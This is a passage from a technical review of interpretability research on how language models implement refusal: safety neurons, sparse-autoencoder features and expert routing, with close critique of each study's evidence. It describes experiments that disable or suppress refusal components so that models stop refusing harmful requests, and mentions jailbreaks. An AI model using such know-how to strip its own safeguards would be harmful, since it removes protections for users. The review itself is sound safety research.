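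Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, begin with the model's output instead. Their refusal score $F$ is the average score of words that tend to open refusals, such as "I" and "Sorry", minus the average for words that tend to open helpful answers, such as "Sure". They then compare each harmful prompt with a copy altered to make the harm harder for the model to recognise. A neuron's importance is

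$$I_n = c_n\,\Delta a_n,$$

where $c_n$ is the effect of one unit of the neuron's activation on $F$, and $\Delta a_n$ is the change in its activation between the two prompts. In Qwen3-4B they selected 50 of 350,208 neurons, concentrated in roughly the last fifth of the network.

Positive activation pushes towards refusal for 22 of the 50 neurons and towards compliance for the other 28. One of these 28 could still support refusal by becoming negative on harmful prompts. It could also push towards compliance on other prompts and be inactive on harmful ones, which would make it the opposite of a dormant safety neuron. The importance score would be the same in both cases.

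In the most relevant experiment, Liu and colleagues ran the model on benign prompts but set the 50 neurons to the activations they have on harmful ones. The model refused all six benign prompts tested, and the change accounted for 89.5% of the difference in refusal score between harmful and benign prompts. So the neurons' activations differ between the two kinds of prompt, and that difference strongly affects refusal. But the result doesn't show how active the neurons normally are on benign prompts.

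Chen and colleagues, Herring and colleagues and Liu and colleagues print no activation values for benign prompts, only differences or results derived from them. *Perturbation Probing* comes closest to an absolute measurement, because it gives the combined push of the 50 neurons on 16 harmful prompts:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{50} c_n a_n \approx 38.5.$$

There is no matching figure for benign prompts. If it were about 30, the neurons would be active but below threshold. A figure near zero would be consistent with the neurons being inactive, but it could also result from contributions cancelling out.

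A neuron that was inactive on every benign prompt might still not be a harm detector. With the 50 neurons disabled, Qwen3-4B mostly replaced its stock refusals with warnings that the request was illegal or unethical. The researchers counted only three of 520 replies as compliance, all with disclaimers. They conclude that the neurons control the wording of refusals, not the decision to refuse. Neurons so close to the output could be inactive on benign prompts because the model isn't about to write "I'm unable to assist".

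Herring and colleagues count refusals by keyword, so a reply that declines without a standard phrase can look like compliance. The keyword count fell by more than half in six of the eight models. When a language model judged the content of the replies, average scores moved towards compliance by only 6% for Llama and 31% for Qwen. The two measures aren't on the same scale, but the contrast suggests that some of the neurons affect phrasing more than the decision, especially in Llama.

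Harmful prompts don't all activate the same neurons either. When Liu and colleagues repeated their search with prompts about suicide, about two thirds of the top 50 neurons were the same as in the general search. But the top neuron from the general search wasn't among the top 500 for suicide, so a neuron can respond to many kinds of harm and still contribute little on others. The results also vary between models. Disabling the neurons selected in Gemma 2 9B did not change the refusal score.

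### Do base models already contain the mechanism?

A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had chat training. If base models already contain neurons that distinguish harmful from benign requests, safety training might only need to connect that distinction to refusal. Herring and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns an existing ability to tell the two apart into a sparse "refusal gate".

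The same search on the base version of each of the eight models also found neurons that separate harmful from benign prompts, mostly in late layers. Strengthening or weakening these neurons changed the topic or phrasing of the base models' output but didn't produce refusals. In the instruction-tuned models, the corresponding interventions changed whether the model refused.

The claim is that the structure exists before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning changes its function. The evidence for the first part is weaker than it seems, because comparing any two sets of prompts produces a ranking with a top 0.1%. The researchers also applied their method to questions about capital cities and to subject-verb agreement, and found that the late layers aren't specific to harm. The table gives the share of the top 200 neurons that lie in the last three layers, and the share of the instruction-tuned model's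 neurons that also appear in the base model's top 200.

| Task | Llama 3.2 1B: last three layers, base / tuned | Llama 3.2 1B: shared | Qwen2.5 3B: last three layers, base / tuned | Qwen2.5 3B: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 82% / 87% | 8.5% | 72.5% / 58% | 14% |
| Capital cities | 89% / 86.5% | 14.5% | 61.5% / 68.5% | 29% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 80.5% / 82.5% | 19.5% | 62.5% / 57.5% | 12% |

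Neurons for capitals and grammar are about as concentrated in late layers as refusal neurons. This may partly reflect larger activations in those layers, since the method doesn't adjust for each neuron's usual range. Only 17 of the 200 refusal neurons in the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and 28 of the 200 in the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B also appear in the base model's list. This overlap is larger than chance would produce, but it doesn't support the idea that fine-tuning gives the same neurons a new function.

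*Perturbation Probing* suggests how different neurons could end up on such a list without much change to their own weights. Liu and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B. All the weight changes above their threshold were in attention, and none involved the 50 neurons they had identified. The changes in attention could send different information to existing neurons, so that different neurons come to separate harmful from benign prompts. But this is only one pair of models, and many small changes to MLP weights could add up without any one passing the threshold.

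The same comparison gives a refusal score of about +4 for the base model and +16 for the tuned one. Liu and colleagues interpret the +4 as weak safety behaviour that was already present before tuning. But many kinds of text begin with "I", and there is no base-model score for benign prompts. If the base model also scored +4 on those, its refusal score would not be evidence that it responds to harm.

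The behaviour of base models is better evidence. *SafeEvo* reports that Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B refused about 48% and 35% of harmful queries before any alignment training. (The paper's lowest figure, about 15%, is for Mistral 7B, but its experimental settings list that model as the instruction-tuned version.) The two base models refused only 0.8% and 5.2% of 250 benign prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The harmful and benign prompts come from different datasets, so topic and form may explain some of the gap, but the gap is still hard to explain unless pretraining creates some connection between harm and refusal.

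This seems to conflict with the finding that the neurons in base models don't control refusal. Part of the explanation is that many of the base models Herring and colleagues studied rarely refused. The smaller Llama models refused 4% of harmful prompts or fewer, which leaves little to reduce. The finding holds less well for the largest models, since disabling the selected neurons reduced refusals from 35% to 21% in the base version of Qwen2.5 72B and from 12% to 3% in Llama 3.1 70B. The two studies also select neurons differently. Herring and colleagues look for neurons whose activity differs between harmful and benign prompts, while *SafeEvo* looks for components that can produce a refusal.

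### Would the isolated circuit also refuse benign requests?

When run alone, the small circuits in *SafeEvo* refused all 50 harmful test queries, far more than the full models did. This could suggest that the circuits are a dedicated mechanism, but the difference from the full models needs an explanation.

To find a circuit, the researchers gave every output of the three weight matrices in each MLP block an on-off switch. They then trained the switches so that the retained part of the network would refuse harmful prompts and the rest would not. The training used 100 harmful prompts and no benign ones, so the objective did not discourage a circuit that refuses everything.

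The circuit still runs with all of the attention blocks in place, because the switches apply only to the MLP blocks. The retained MLP parts may therefore still receive information about harm.

*SafeEvo* gives no refusal rate for the isolated circuit on benign queries, and no activation values for its components. It does report benign refusal rates for complete models after safety training that changed only the circuit's weights. With one training method, Llama 3 8B refused 1.6% of benign XSTest prompts and Qwen2.5 7B refused 6.8%. Those models still had all their other MLP components, which could have prevented refusals, so we can't infer from these rates what the circuit would do without them.

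Some evidence suggests that part of the gating happens outside the circuit. The complete Llama 3 8B refused about half of the harmful queries, but it refused all of them when only the circuit was left in its MLP blocks. The removed components must normally prevent some of those refusals, and they might do the same for benign requests. However, removing over 99% of the MLP components may make the network behave in ways that the complete one never does.

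The circuit also isn't unique. Separate searches on the same model found circuits with an average overlap of only 0.26 out of 1. Many different groups of components can apparently produce refusals, so a neuron's membership in one group is weak evidence that it exists to produce them. General damage can also change how often these models refuse. Removing a random set of components the same size as the circuit reduced Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate from 61% to 23% on another set of harmful prompts, although the same kind of control slightly increased refusals in Mistral.

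Running the isolated circuit on the XSTest prompts and on plainly harmless requests would test whether it responds to harm. If it refused those too, it would be a mechanism for writing refusals, and the components that normally suppress it on benign prompts would lie outside it. If it answered sensibly, the retained MLP parts and attention would be enough to distinguish harmful from benign requests. It might instead produce nonsense because so few MLP components remain, and a low refusal rate would then be weak evidence about gating.

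## Do internal features for harm and refusal fire on benign prompts?

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a neuron involved in refusal may also fire on a soup recipe for an unrelated reason. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions in the same space. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to separate these directions, and researchers call each direction it finds a feature. At any token, a feature is either exactly zero or active with some positive strength, so whether it is dormant seems to be a yes-or-no question.

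### What "off" means for a feature

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on three chat models from the Qwen3 family. Each autoencoder takes a vector $x$ from the model, such as the residual stream at one token, and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

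The first step, the encoder, turns the vector into a much longer list with one number per feature, and $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0,$$

where the last term counts the active features. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them.

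He and colleagues use a version called JumpReLU, in which each feature has its own learned threshold. A feature with a threshold of 2 turns an input of 2.1 into an activation of 2.1, and an input of 1.9 into zero. Another version, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses TopK with 65,536 features and a $k$ of 100. With TopK, whether a feature is active depends on the other features' values at that token. In *Feature Drift*'s setup, a harm feature with a value of 3 is active if fewer than 100 other features have larger values, and zero otherwise.

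So "off" has an exact meaning, but the threshold belongs to the autoencoder, not the language model. When the input is 1.9, the autoencoder leaves whatever produced that value out of its reconstruction, but the residual stream still contains it and later layers can respond to it. A feature that is off could therefore correspond to a signal that is present in the model but below the autoencoder's threshold.

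Researchers also choose how many features are active. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses five autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with between 11 and 310 active features per token out of about 16,000. A weak response to harm might count as zero in the sparsest autoencoder but as an active feature in the densest.

Even in the densest autoencoder in this report, about 98% of features are at zero on a typical token. The autoencoder in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) has 2.1 million features and keeps 64 active per token, so the average feature is active on roughly one token in 33,000. A feature for Roman coins would also be inactive on nearly every prompt, so a harm feature that is off during a soup recipe may show only that the autoencoder is sparse. Benign prompts that share words or topics with harmful ones are a more informative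 test.

The features an autoencoder learns depend on how researchers train it. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, two autoencoders for a layer of Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30% of their features. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* also reports that an autoencoder trained on web text failed to break a small Qwen chat model's refusal direction into a few interpretable features, while one trained on chat data did better. A search with the web-text autoencoder could miss refusal features because it never learned them, and researchers could easily mistake their absence for dormancy.

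### Four pools of prompts and one score

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Faaiz Joad and colleagues, gives the most detailed comparison of features across kinds of refusal. It uses eleven sets of prompts. Seven involve safety, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four contain requests that a model shouldn't simply answer, for reasons unrelated to harm: they are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person.

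Joad and colleagues also sort harmful and benign prompts by whether the model refused or answered them, which gives four pools. For the four prompt sets unrelated to danger, "harmful" only means that the model should not have given a straightforward answer.

The measurements come from Gemma 2 9B, at the template token just before the reply. A feature's firing rate $f_j$ in a pool is the share of prompts on which feature $j$ is above zero at that token. The separation score is

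$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{harmful, refused}) - f_j(\text{benign, answered}).$$

This is an improvement on differences in average activation, because a firing rate of zero would mean the feature is silent on every prompt in the pool. But the score subtracts one rate from the other, and it leaves two pools out. Three invented features show what this hides:

| | Harmful, refused | Harmful, answered | Benign, refused | Benign, answered | Score |
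|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Feature 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Feature 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Features 1, 2 and 3 all score 0.6, but they fire in different situations. Feature 1 responds to harm whether or not the model refuses, while Feature 2 fires when the model refuses, even if the request is harmless. Feature 3 is active on four in ten ordinary prompts that the model answers.

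The score does limit how active a feature can be on benign prompts. A firing rate can't exceed 1, so

$$f_j(\text{benign, answered}) \le 1 - \Delta_j.$$

A score of 0.6 allows a benign rate of up to 0.4, while a score of 0.95 would allow at most 0.05. Very high scores would therefore be good evidence that features rarely fire on benign prompts.

Joad and colleagues must have calculated the benign firing rates, since the score requires them, but they don't report them in the paper's text or appendices. The appendices cover which features rank highly, how much the rankings overlap and what happens when the researchers amplify the features.

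Publishing the rates would help, but the study's standard sample is only 32 prompts of each kind. A feature that fired on none of 32 benign prompts could still have a true firing rate of up to 9%, at the 95% confidence level. The results also might not carry over to other prompts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examines features that distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones and finds that they perform inconsistently on new datasets.

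Firing rates also don't measure how strongly a feature activates. A feature with an activation of 0.1 on every benign prompt and 10 on every harmful one has a firing rate of 1 in both pools, so its score is zero. The ranking therefore favours features that switch fully on and off, and it can miss those that are always active but much stronger on harmful prompts. Even if every top-ranked feature were silent on benign prompts, we still wouldn't know how common that is among all the features involved in refusal.

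*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a practical harm detector can tolerate a good deal of feature activity on benign prompts. It trains a probe on part of a collection of 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts, and keeps the rest for validation and testing. The probe adds up weighted feature activations, and the researchers set its threshold so that at most 5% of benign validation prompts trigger it. They chose 5% as a target, so it doesn't measure how often individual features fire.

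### A shared core and a specialised tail

For each of the eleven sets, Joad and colleagues list the 1,000 of 16,384 features with the highest separation scores. They report that 878 features appear in all eleven lists at layer 9, 893 at layer 20 and 882 at layer 31. They interpret these as a core of reusable refusal features, with a tail of features specific to particular topics or refusal styles.

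These counts conflict with other tables in the same paper. A feature that appears in all eleven lists must appear in every pair of them, but the lists for CoCoNot's safety prompts and for XSTest share only 787, 767 and 731 features at the three layers. If the pairwise tables are right, the core can't be larger than those numbers. A core of that size would still be far larger than chance, since two random lists of 1,000 would share about 61 features.

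Most of the features in these lists probably have low scores. The firing rates of all features add up to the average number of active features per prompt. The average firing rate of 1,000 features is therefore at most 0.31 with 310 active features per prompt, and at most 0.068 with 68. Unless the autoencoder is unusually dense at the template token, most of the listed features can fire on only a small share of refused prompts. If fewer than 1,000 features have a positive score, the rest of each list would be ties at or below zero, and the lists might agree partly because the ranking breaks ties the same way each time.

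The benign prompts may also contribute to the agreement, since ten of the eleven sets take theirs from the same collection, WildGuardMix. But the overlap with XSTest, which has its own benign prompts, suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

Any core feature with a positive score in all eleven sets must fire on some harmless requests that the model refuses. So these features can't be specific to harm, even if they don't fire on the requests the model answers. They may respond to something broader, such as requests that call for something other than a direct answer.

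The descriptions of individual features support this. GPT-4 labelled ten of the highest-ranked features, based on the 20 prompts that activated each one most strongly. It gave one feature three different labels, depending on the prompts: requests with missing input on the combined data, malware and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) on prompts about crime, and transcribing attached media on unsupported requests. So a benign request to transcribe a recording can apparently activate the same feature as a request for malware.

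Features in the tail are more likely to be inactive on ordinary prompts. Some appear only with requests for harassment, threats or criminal instructions, while others appear with requests for stock tips or audio transcription. But a specific label doesn't guarantee that a feature responds only to harmful intent. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that features for "risky behavior" are active on the word "overdosing", which a nurse might also use when asking about the signs of an overdose.

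A feature's label is also an unreliable guide to when it fires. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) assigned features to categories of harm according to the prompts that activated them. Three people then categorized the same features from their descriptions and strongest examples. The majority's choice matched the activation-based category only 13% of the time. A feature labeled as being about threats might therefore fire on many other prompts.

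Some searches for refusal features don't use benign prompts. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) starts with one refusal of a request for a weapon-making manual and collects features active on at least two tokens of the reply, which produces fewer than 100 candidates. He et al. use a similar method with a refused hacking request. Any feature active in polite first-person replies could pass this first step, including one that fires whenever the model writes "I".

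### Amplifying features on benign prompts

Joad and colleagues tested whether the features affect refusal. For each set, they averaged the directions of the ten highest-ranked features and added the result to Gemma's residual stream. They used 200 prompts, 50 from each pool, so the model initially refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones. The table gives the refusal rates for four of the eleven directions.

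| Source of the direction | Strength 10: harmful / benign | Strength 30: harmful / benign | Strength 60: harmful / benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 66% / 49% | 89% / 70% | 100% / 100% |
| Inappropriate topics | 62% / 47% | 77% / 49% | 100% / 95% |
| Treating the model as a person | 59% / 48% | 70% / 59% | 94% / 95% |
| Unsupported requests | 54% / 52% | 58% / 56% | 71% / 65% |

As the strength increases, the model refuses more prompts, both harmful and benign. Directions made from random features had much weaker and less regular effects. The researchers conclude that different refusal features act like a single control over whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how it explains the refusal. Directions from harmful categories tend to make Gemma mention safety or ethics, while some of the others make it cite its lack of a body or say that it doesn't understand.

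How selectively steering increases refusals depends on its strength. At strength 30, the direction for inappropriate topics raised refusals of harmful prompts from 50% to 77% but barely changed the rate on benign prompts, so harmful prompts were easier to push into refusal. At strength 60, this selectivity had almost disappeared. It could reverse in Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 98% of benign prompts and only 59% of harmful ones at the strongest setting of the crime direction.

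As with the yoga example, these results don't show whether the features were at zero or just low on benign prompts beforehand. Benign refusals could rise gradually because some prompts were already close to the threshold, or because the features were at zero on every benign prompt and the prompts differed in other ways that affect refusal.

In a similar experiment in *Feature Drift*, Galichin and colleagues selected features differently. They ranked features in Gemma 2 2B by how much more active they were on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and combined the top 64 into an approximate refusal direction. Adding this direction made the chat model refuse about half of the harmless prompts. A direction built from the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in the base model caused refusals less than 5% of the time. Only 5 of the 64 features were in both lists.

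The researchers interpret this as evidence that chat training changes when existing features activate. This interpretation fits the small overlap between base and chat models in the neuron studies. But the researchers select features by the difference in activation, so we don't know how strongly those features activate on harmless prompts.

The approximation in *Feature Drift* also leaves out much of the refusal direction. Its cosine similarity with the full direction was 0.51, so it accounts for about a quarter of that direction's squared length ($0.51^2 \approx 0.26$). Joad and colleagues obtained similarities between 0.85 and 0.97, but they used a different model and autoencoder and weighted the features by their activations. With a match as poor as 0.51, all 64 features could be at zero on a benign prompt while most of the refusal direction remained unmeasured.

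### Backup features are dormant in a different sense

Prakash and colleagues tested which features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B had to be suppressed to stop the models refusing harmful prompts. They were surprised to find that many of these features had zero activation on the harmful prompts. This was true of 77 features in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, but it is unclear from the counts whether each feature was at zero on every prompt or only on some.

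Suppressing only the active features disrupted refusal on far fewer prompts than suppressing the inactive ones as well. Prakash and colleagues explain this with the "hydra effect", in which removing one component causes another to become active and compensate for it. They describe the inactive features as redundant features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed.

This is real evidence of dormant components, but it concerns a different kind of dormancy from the one in the usual claim about safety components:

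| | Ordinary benign prompt | Harmful prompt | Harmful prompt with other refusal features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature that switches on for harm | Off | On | Depends on the feature |
| Backup feature | Off, if it is dormant here too | Off | On |

A backup feature becomes active when another component fails, so harm in the prompt isn't enough to activate it. If it is off on both refused harmful prompts and answered benign ones, its separation score is zero, and Joad and colleagues' method would not find it. It also couldn't be used to flag harmful prompts in an intact model. Prakash and colleagues studied the redundancy on harmful prompts, so they don't establish how these features behave on benign ones.

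They did test forcing some features to activate on benign prompts. When they set the features to high values while Gemma answered a question about the benefits of meditation, it replied, "Meditation is illegal and I will not answer your question." At smaller values, it described meditation as potentially harmful. Llama didn't clearly refuse, but some of its replies became confused and included the word "no". So at least in Gemma, the backup features can promote refusal on a benign prompt when activated.

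It is less clear that the redundant features take over harm detection. In Llama, 74% of them became active on the template's special tokens after suppression, and about 97% of those did so on the beginning-of-text token. Attention heads cannot read from later positions, so the model has no access to the user's request at this first token. Any difference there between harmful and benign prompts must therefore come from which features the researchers suppressed.

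Most of Llama's backup features therefore can't be recognising harm at the position where they become active. They might supply a tonic (constant) signal, or be a side effect of disturbing the first token. About 31% of them had descriptions involving punctuation or programming syntax, which somewhat supports the side-effect explanation. In Gemma, the features became active on a wider range of tokens, and the first token accounted for only 16% of the activity, so more of them could be responding to the request. Suppressing the same features on matched harmful and benign prompts would show whether the backups in either model become active only when the prompt is harmful, or whenever the features they replace are suppressed.

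## Do mixture-of-experts models keep experts in reserve for harmful requests?

Most of the models covered so far compute every neuron and attention head on every token, so a dormant component in them is one whose output is close to zero. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP block in a layer with a set of separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The other experts don't run at all on that token, so researchers can count how often each expert runs on benign and harmful prompts.

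### How a router switches experts off

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, describe the usual mechanism. Let $x$ be the residual stream at one token. The router multiplies $x$ by a weight matrix $\Psi$ to get one score per expert, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(\Psi x), \qquad y = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_e\,\text{FFN}_e(x).$$

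The layer then runs only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities, and $y$ is the weighted sum of their outputs. Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and runs two per token in each layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs eight. Experts with the same index in different layers are unrelated, so researchers count layer–expert pairs. Mixtral has 256 pairs and Qwen3 has 6,144.

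Most experts are therefore off on any given token, whatever the prompt. The average Qwen3 expert runs on one token in sixteen. But if the router chose experts at random, each expert would run at least once in about 96% of 50-token prompts. An expert kept in reserve for harmful requests would have to stay off through nearly every token of nearly every benign prompt. Training probably makes this less likely, because developers often train routers to spread tokens evenly over the experts, and most training text is benign.

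### What SAFEX means by detection and control experts

*SAFEX* (2025) looks for the experts that refusal depends on, using three groups of prompts: plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (the same requests rewritten to get round refusal) and benign requests. For each group, it estimates how likely the router is to pick expert $e$ in layer $l$:

$$p(e \mid X) = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \mathbb{1}\!\left[e_{l,t}^{(i)} = e\right]}{\sum_i T_i}.$$

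The numerator counts the tokens the router sends to the expert, and the denominator counts all tokens, including those in the model's reply. The formula assumes one expert per token in each layer, although the models in the study use between two and eight.

The ranking could depend on which prompts happen to be in the sample. The researchers therefore draw several samples from each group, list the most frequently picked experts in each sample, and keep only those that appear in every list. Write $\mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}$ for the resulting set. The two kinds of safety expert are then

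$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{detection}} = \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(\text{harmful}) \cap \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(\text{jailbreak}),$$
$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{control}} = \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(\text{harmful}) \setminus \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(\text{jailbreak}).$$

The reasoning is that a jailbreak still contains the harmful request, so experts that are active on both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks may recognise harm. Models refuse jailbreaks less often, so experts that drop out of the top set on jailbreaks may produce refusals.

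Neither definition uses the benign prompts. To see why this matters, suppose an expert enters the top set when the router picks it on at least 10% of tokens:

| Invented expert | Plain harmful | Jailbreak | Benign | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0% | Detection |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% | Detection |
| 3 | 20% | 2% | 20% | Control |
| 4 | 1% | 0% | 0% | None |

Expert 2 might process commas, and Expert 3 might process short, plainly worded requests, which jailbreaks usually aren't. Both get a safety label even though they run just as often on benign prompts. Expert 4 runs only on harmful requests, perhaps only at the token where the model begins to refuse, and it runs too rarely to get a label. The definitions therefore can't show that an expert is dormant on benign prompts, and they can miss experts that are.

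*SAFEX* plots the most frequently picked experts for benign prompts in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen3. The patterns resemble those for plain harmful requests, while jailbreaks shift them noticeably. This is evidence against a large reserve, because models refuse plain harmful requests most reliably and so should use the reserve most for them. It also suggests that many control experts are active on benign prompts. But the comparison is visual and covers only the most frequently picked experts, so it could easily miss a few like Expert 4.

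The study's follow-up tests don't answer the question either. Disabling the control experts, between two and twelve per model, made all four models refuse fewer harmful requests. This shows that the experts contribute to refusal, but it doesn't show whether they are inactive on benign prompts. For the detection experts, the researchers trained a probe on each expert's average output. These probes distinguished harmful from benign prompts better than probes on randomly chosen nearby experts. But a probe can do this even if the expert runs on every prompt, as long as its output differs between harmful and benign ones. Frequently picked experts may also have an advantage, because their average output covers more tokens and is less noisy.

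### How much routing changes when a prompt is harmful

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compares each expert's share of the routing in its layer, averaged separately over ten benign and ten harmful prompts. With eight experts per layer, the average share is 0.125. An expert counts as favouring harmful prompts if its share on them is at least 0.08 and at least 0.05 higher than on benign prompts. The reverse rule identifies experts that favour benign prompts. Of the 256 layer–expert pairs, 216 are shared, 22 favour benign prompts and 18 favour harmful ones.

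The 18 aren't necessarily reserve experts. An expert whose share rises from 0.10 on benign prompts to 0.15 on harmful ones would be among them, while one that rises from 0 to 0.04 would count as shared. Shares in a layer add up to 1, so if two sets of prompts are routed differently, each set will use some experts more than the other set does. Comparing cooking questions with legal ones might give similar numbers.

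Ten prompts per group is also a very small sample. If each prompt had 20 tokens and the router chose independently for each token, chance alone would push about five of the 256 pairs past the 0.05 gap. The actual number of chance results is probably higher, because Mixtral often sends neighbouring tokens to the same expert, especially in later layers. Siddiky inspected the scores, picked both thresholds to isolate a small group, and calls the result a heuristic filter. The split into 216, 22 and 18 is best read as a rough description of those 20 prompts.

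The effective number of experts, $e^{H}$, is a measure that needs no threshold, where $H$ is the entropy of the shares in a layer. It equals 8 if Mixtral uses all eight experts equally and 1 if it uses only one. Siddiky found an average of 6.74 on benign prompts and 6.87 on harmful ones, so both kinds of prompt use nearly the whole layer.

*Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026) repeated the routing comparison with 500 benign and 500 harmful prompts on five models. The table gives the effective number as a percentage of the experts in a layer. Its last column compares the ten layer–expert pairs used most on benign prompts with the ten used most on harmful prompts.

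| Model | Experts per layer | Run per token | Effective number, benign / harmful | Top ten in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 90.0% / 89.0% | 4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 4 | 74.5% / 74.6% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 64 | 6 | 61.4% / 58.9% | 6 |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 63.6% / 60.8% | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 34.8% / 34.5% | 7 |

For Mixtral, these percentages correspond to 7.20 experts on benign prompts and 7.12 on harmful ones, which reverses the small difference in the first study. Mixtral also has the lowest overlap, but this is weak evidence of specialisation because the model uses its experts almost equally, so slight differences are enough to reorder the top ten.

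In all five models, routing was concentrated in fewer experts on harmful prompts than on benign ones. OLMoE needed about 75 fewer of its 1,024 experts to cover 90% of the routing on harmful prompts. We might expect the reverse if harmful prompts switched on additional experts. The difference may have little to do with harm, since the two groups of prompts came from different collections and a narrower range of topics would also concentrate the routing.

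Siddiky and colleagues also report the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the average routing distributions on benign prompts, $P$, and on harmful prompts, $Q$:

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_e P_e \log_2\frac{2P_e}{P_e+Q_e} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_e Q_e \log_2\frac{2Q_e}{P_e+Q_e}.$$

The score is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no experts in common. The five models scored between 0.0074 and 0.0408.

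These values limit the size of any reserve. Suppose some experts never run on the benign prompts and together receive a share $m$ of the routing on the harmful ones. Each has $P_e = 0$ and so adds $Q_e/2$ to the divergence, for a total of $m/2$. The remaining experts' contributions can't be negative, so $m \le 2 \times \text{JSD}$. Experts that never run on benign prompts can therefore receive at most 1.5% of the routing on harmful prompts in the model with the lowest divergence, and at most 8.2% in the one with the highest.

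This rules out a large reserve but not a small one, which could be enough. The twelve control experts that *SAFEX* found in Qwen3 make up 0.2% of the model's experts. None of these studies reports how many experts ran on harmful prompts but never on benign ones, although the routing records would make this easy to count.

Some of the remaining difference in routing reflects the subject of a prompt. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of requests that share a topic and structure but differ in whether they are harmful. The average routing divergence within a pair was 0.1006, against 0.2362 and 0.2282 in two comparisons of randomly paired queries. (These figures are higher than those of Siddiky and colleagues because individual queries differ more than averages over hundreds of them.) Routing therefore changes when a request becomes harmful, but less than half as much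 as it does between unrelated requests. The change within a pair may also partly reflect the altered words rather than the harmfulness of the request.

Reserved experts might also activate only when the model starts to write a refusal, which measurements on prompts alone would miss. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving three models the same harmful query followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer, and recording which experts each model used. A refusal and a compliant answer to the same query used more similar experts than refusals of different queries did. If refusals depended mainly on a dedicated set of experts, refusals of different queries should have had more similar routing.

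Zhang and colleagues conclude that the router mostly responds to a query's topic, and that largely the same experts can produce different behaviours. An expert that runs on both benign and harmful prompts could still contain neurons that respond selectively to harm, as ordinary models do.

### Do many small experts specialise more than a few large ones?

Marbut and colleagues compared routing in GPT-OSS 20B, OLMoE and Mixtral on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They counted how often each expert was the router's first choice in its layer over the last five tokens of each prompt. In GPT-OSS and OLMoE, the counts differed little between harmful and harmless prompts for most experts, but differed greatly for a few. Mixtral had fewer experts with large differences.

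The researchers suggest that this is because Mixtral has a few large experts, which have to handle many kinds of text. This is plausible, since reserving one expert for harmful requests would leave an eighth of the layer's expert capacity idle most of the time in Mixtral, compared with one sixty-fourth in OLMoE. Each of Mixtral's experts also receives a quarter of all tokens on average, compared with an eighth in the other two models.

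The table shows the entropy of the routing differences when the models had no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's message). Low entropy means a few experts account for most of the difference in routing between harmful and harmless prompts.

| Model | Experts per layer | Parameters per expert | Entropy, first choice only | Entropy, all selected experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
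| GPT-OSS 20B | 32 | 24.9 million | 1.42 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE | 64 | 6.3 million | 1.66 | 2.80 |
| Mixtral | 8 | 176 million | 3.17 | 3.15 |

Counting only the router's first choice makes GPT-OSS and OLMoE look much more specialised than Mixtral. The gap narrows considerably when the count includes every expert that runs. The models also differ in training data and methods, so comparing these three can't isolate the effect of expert size.

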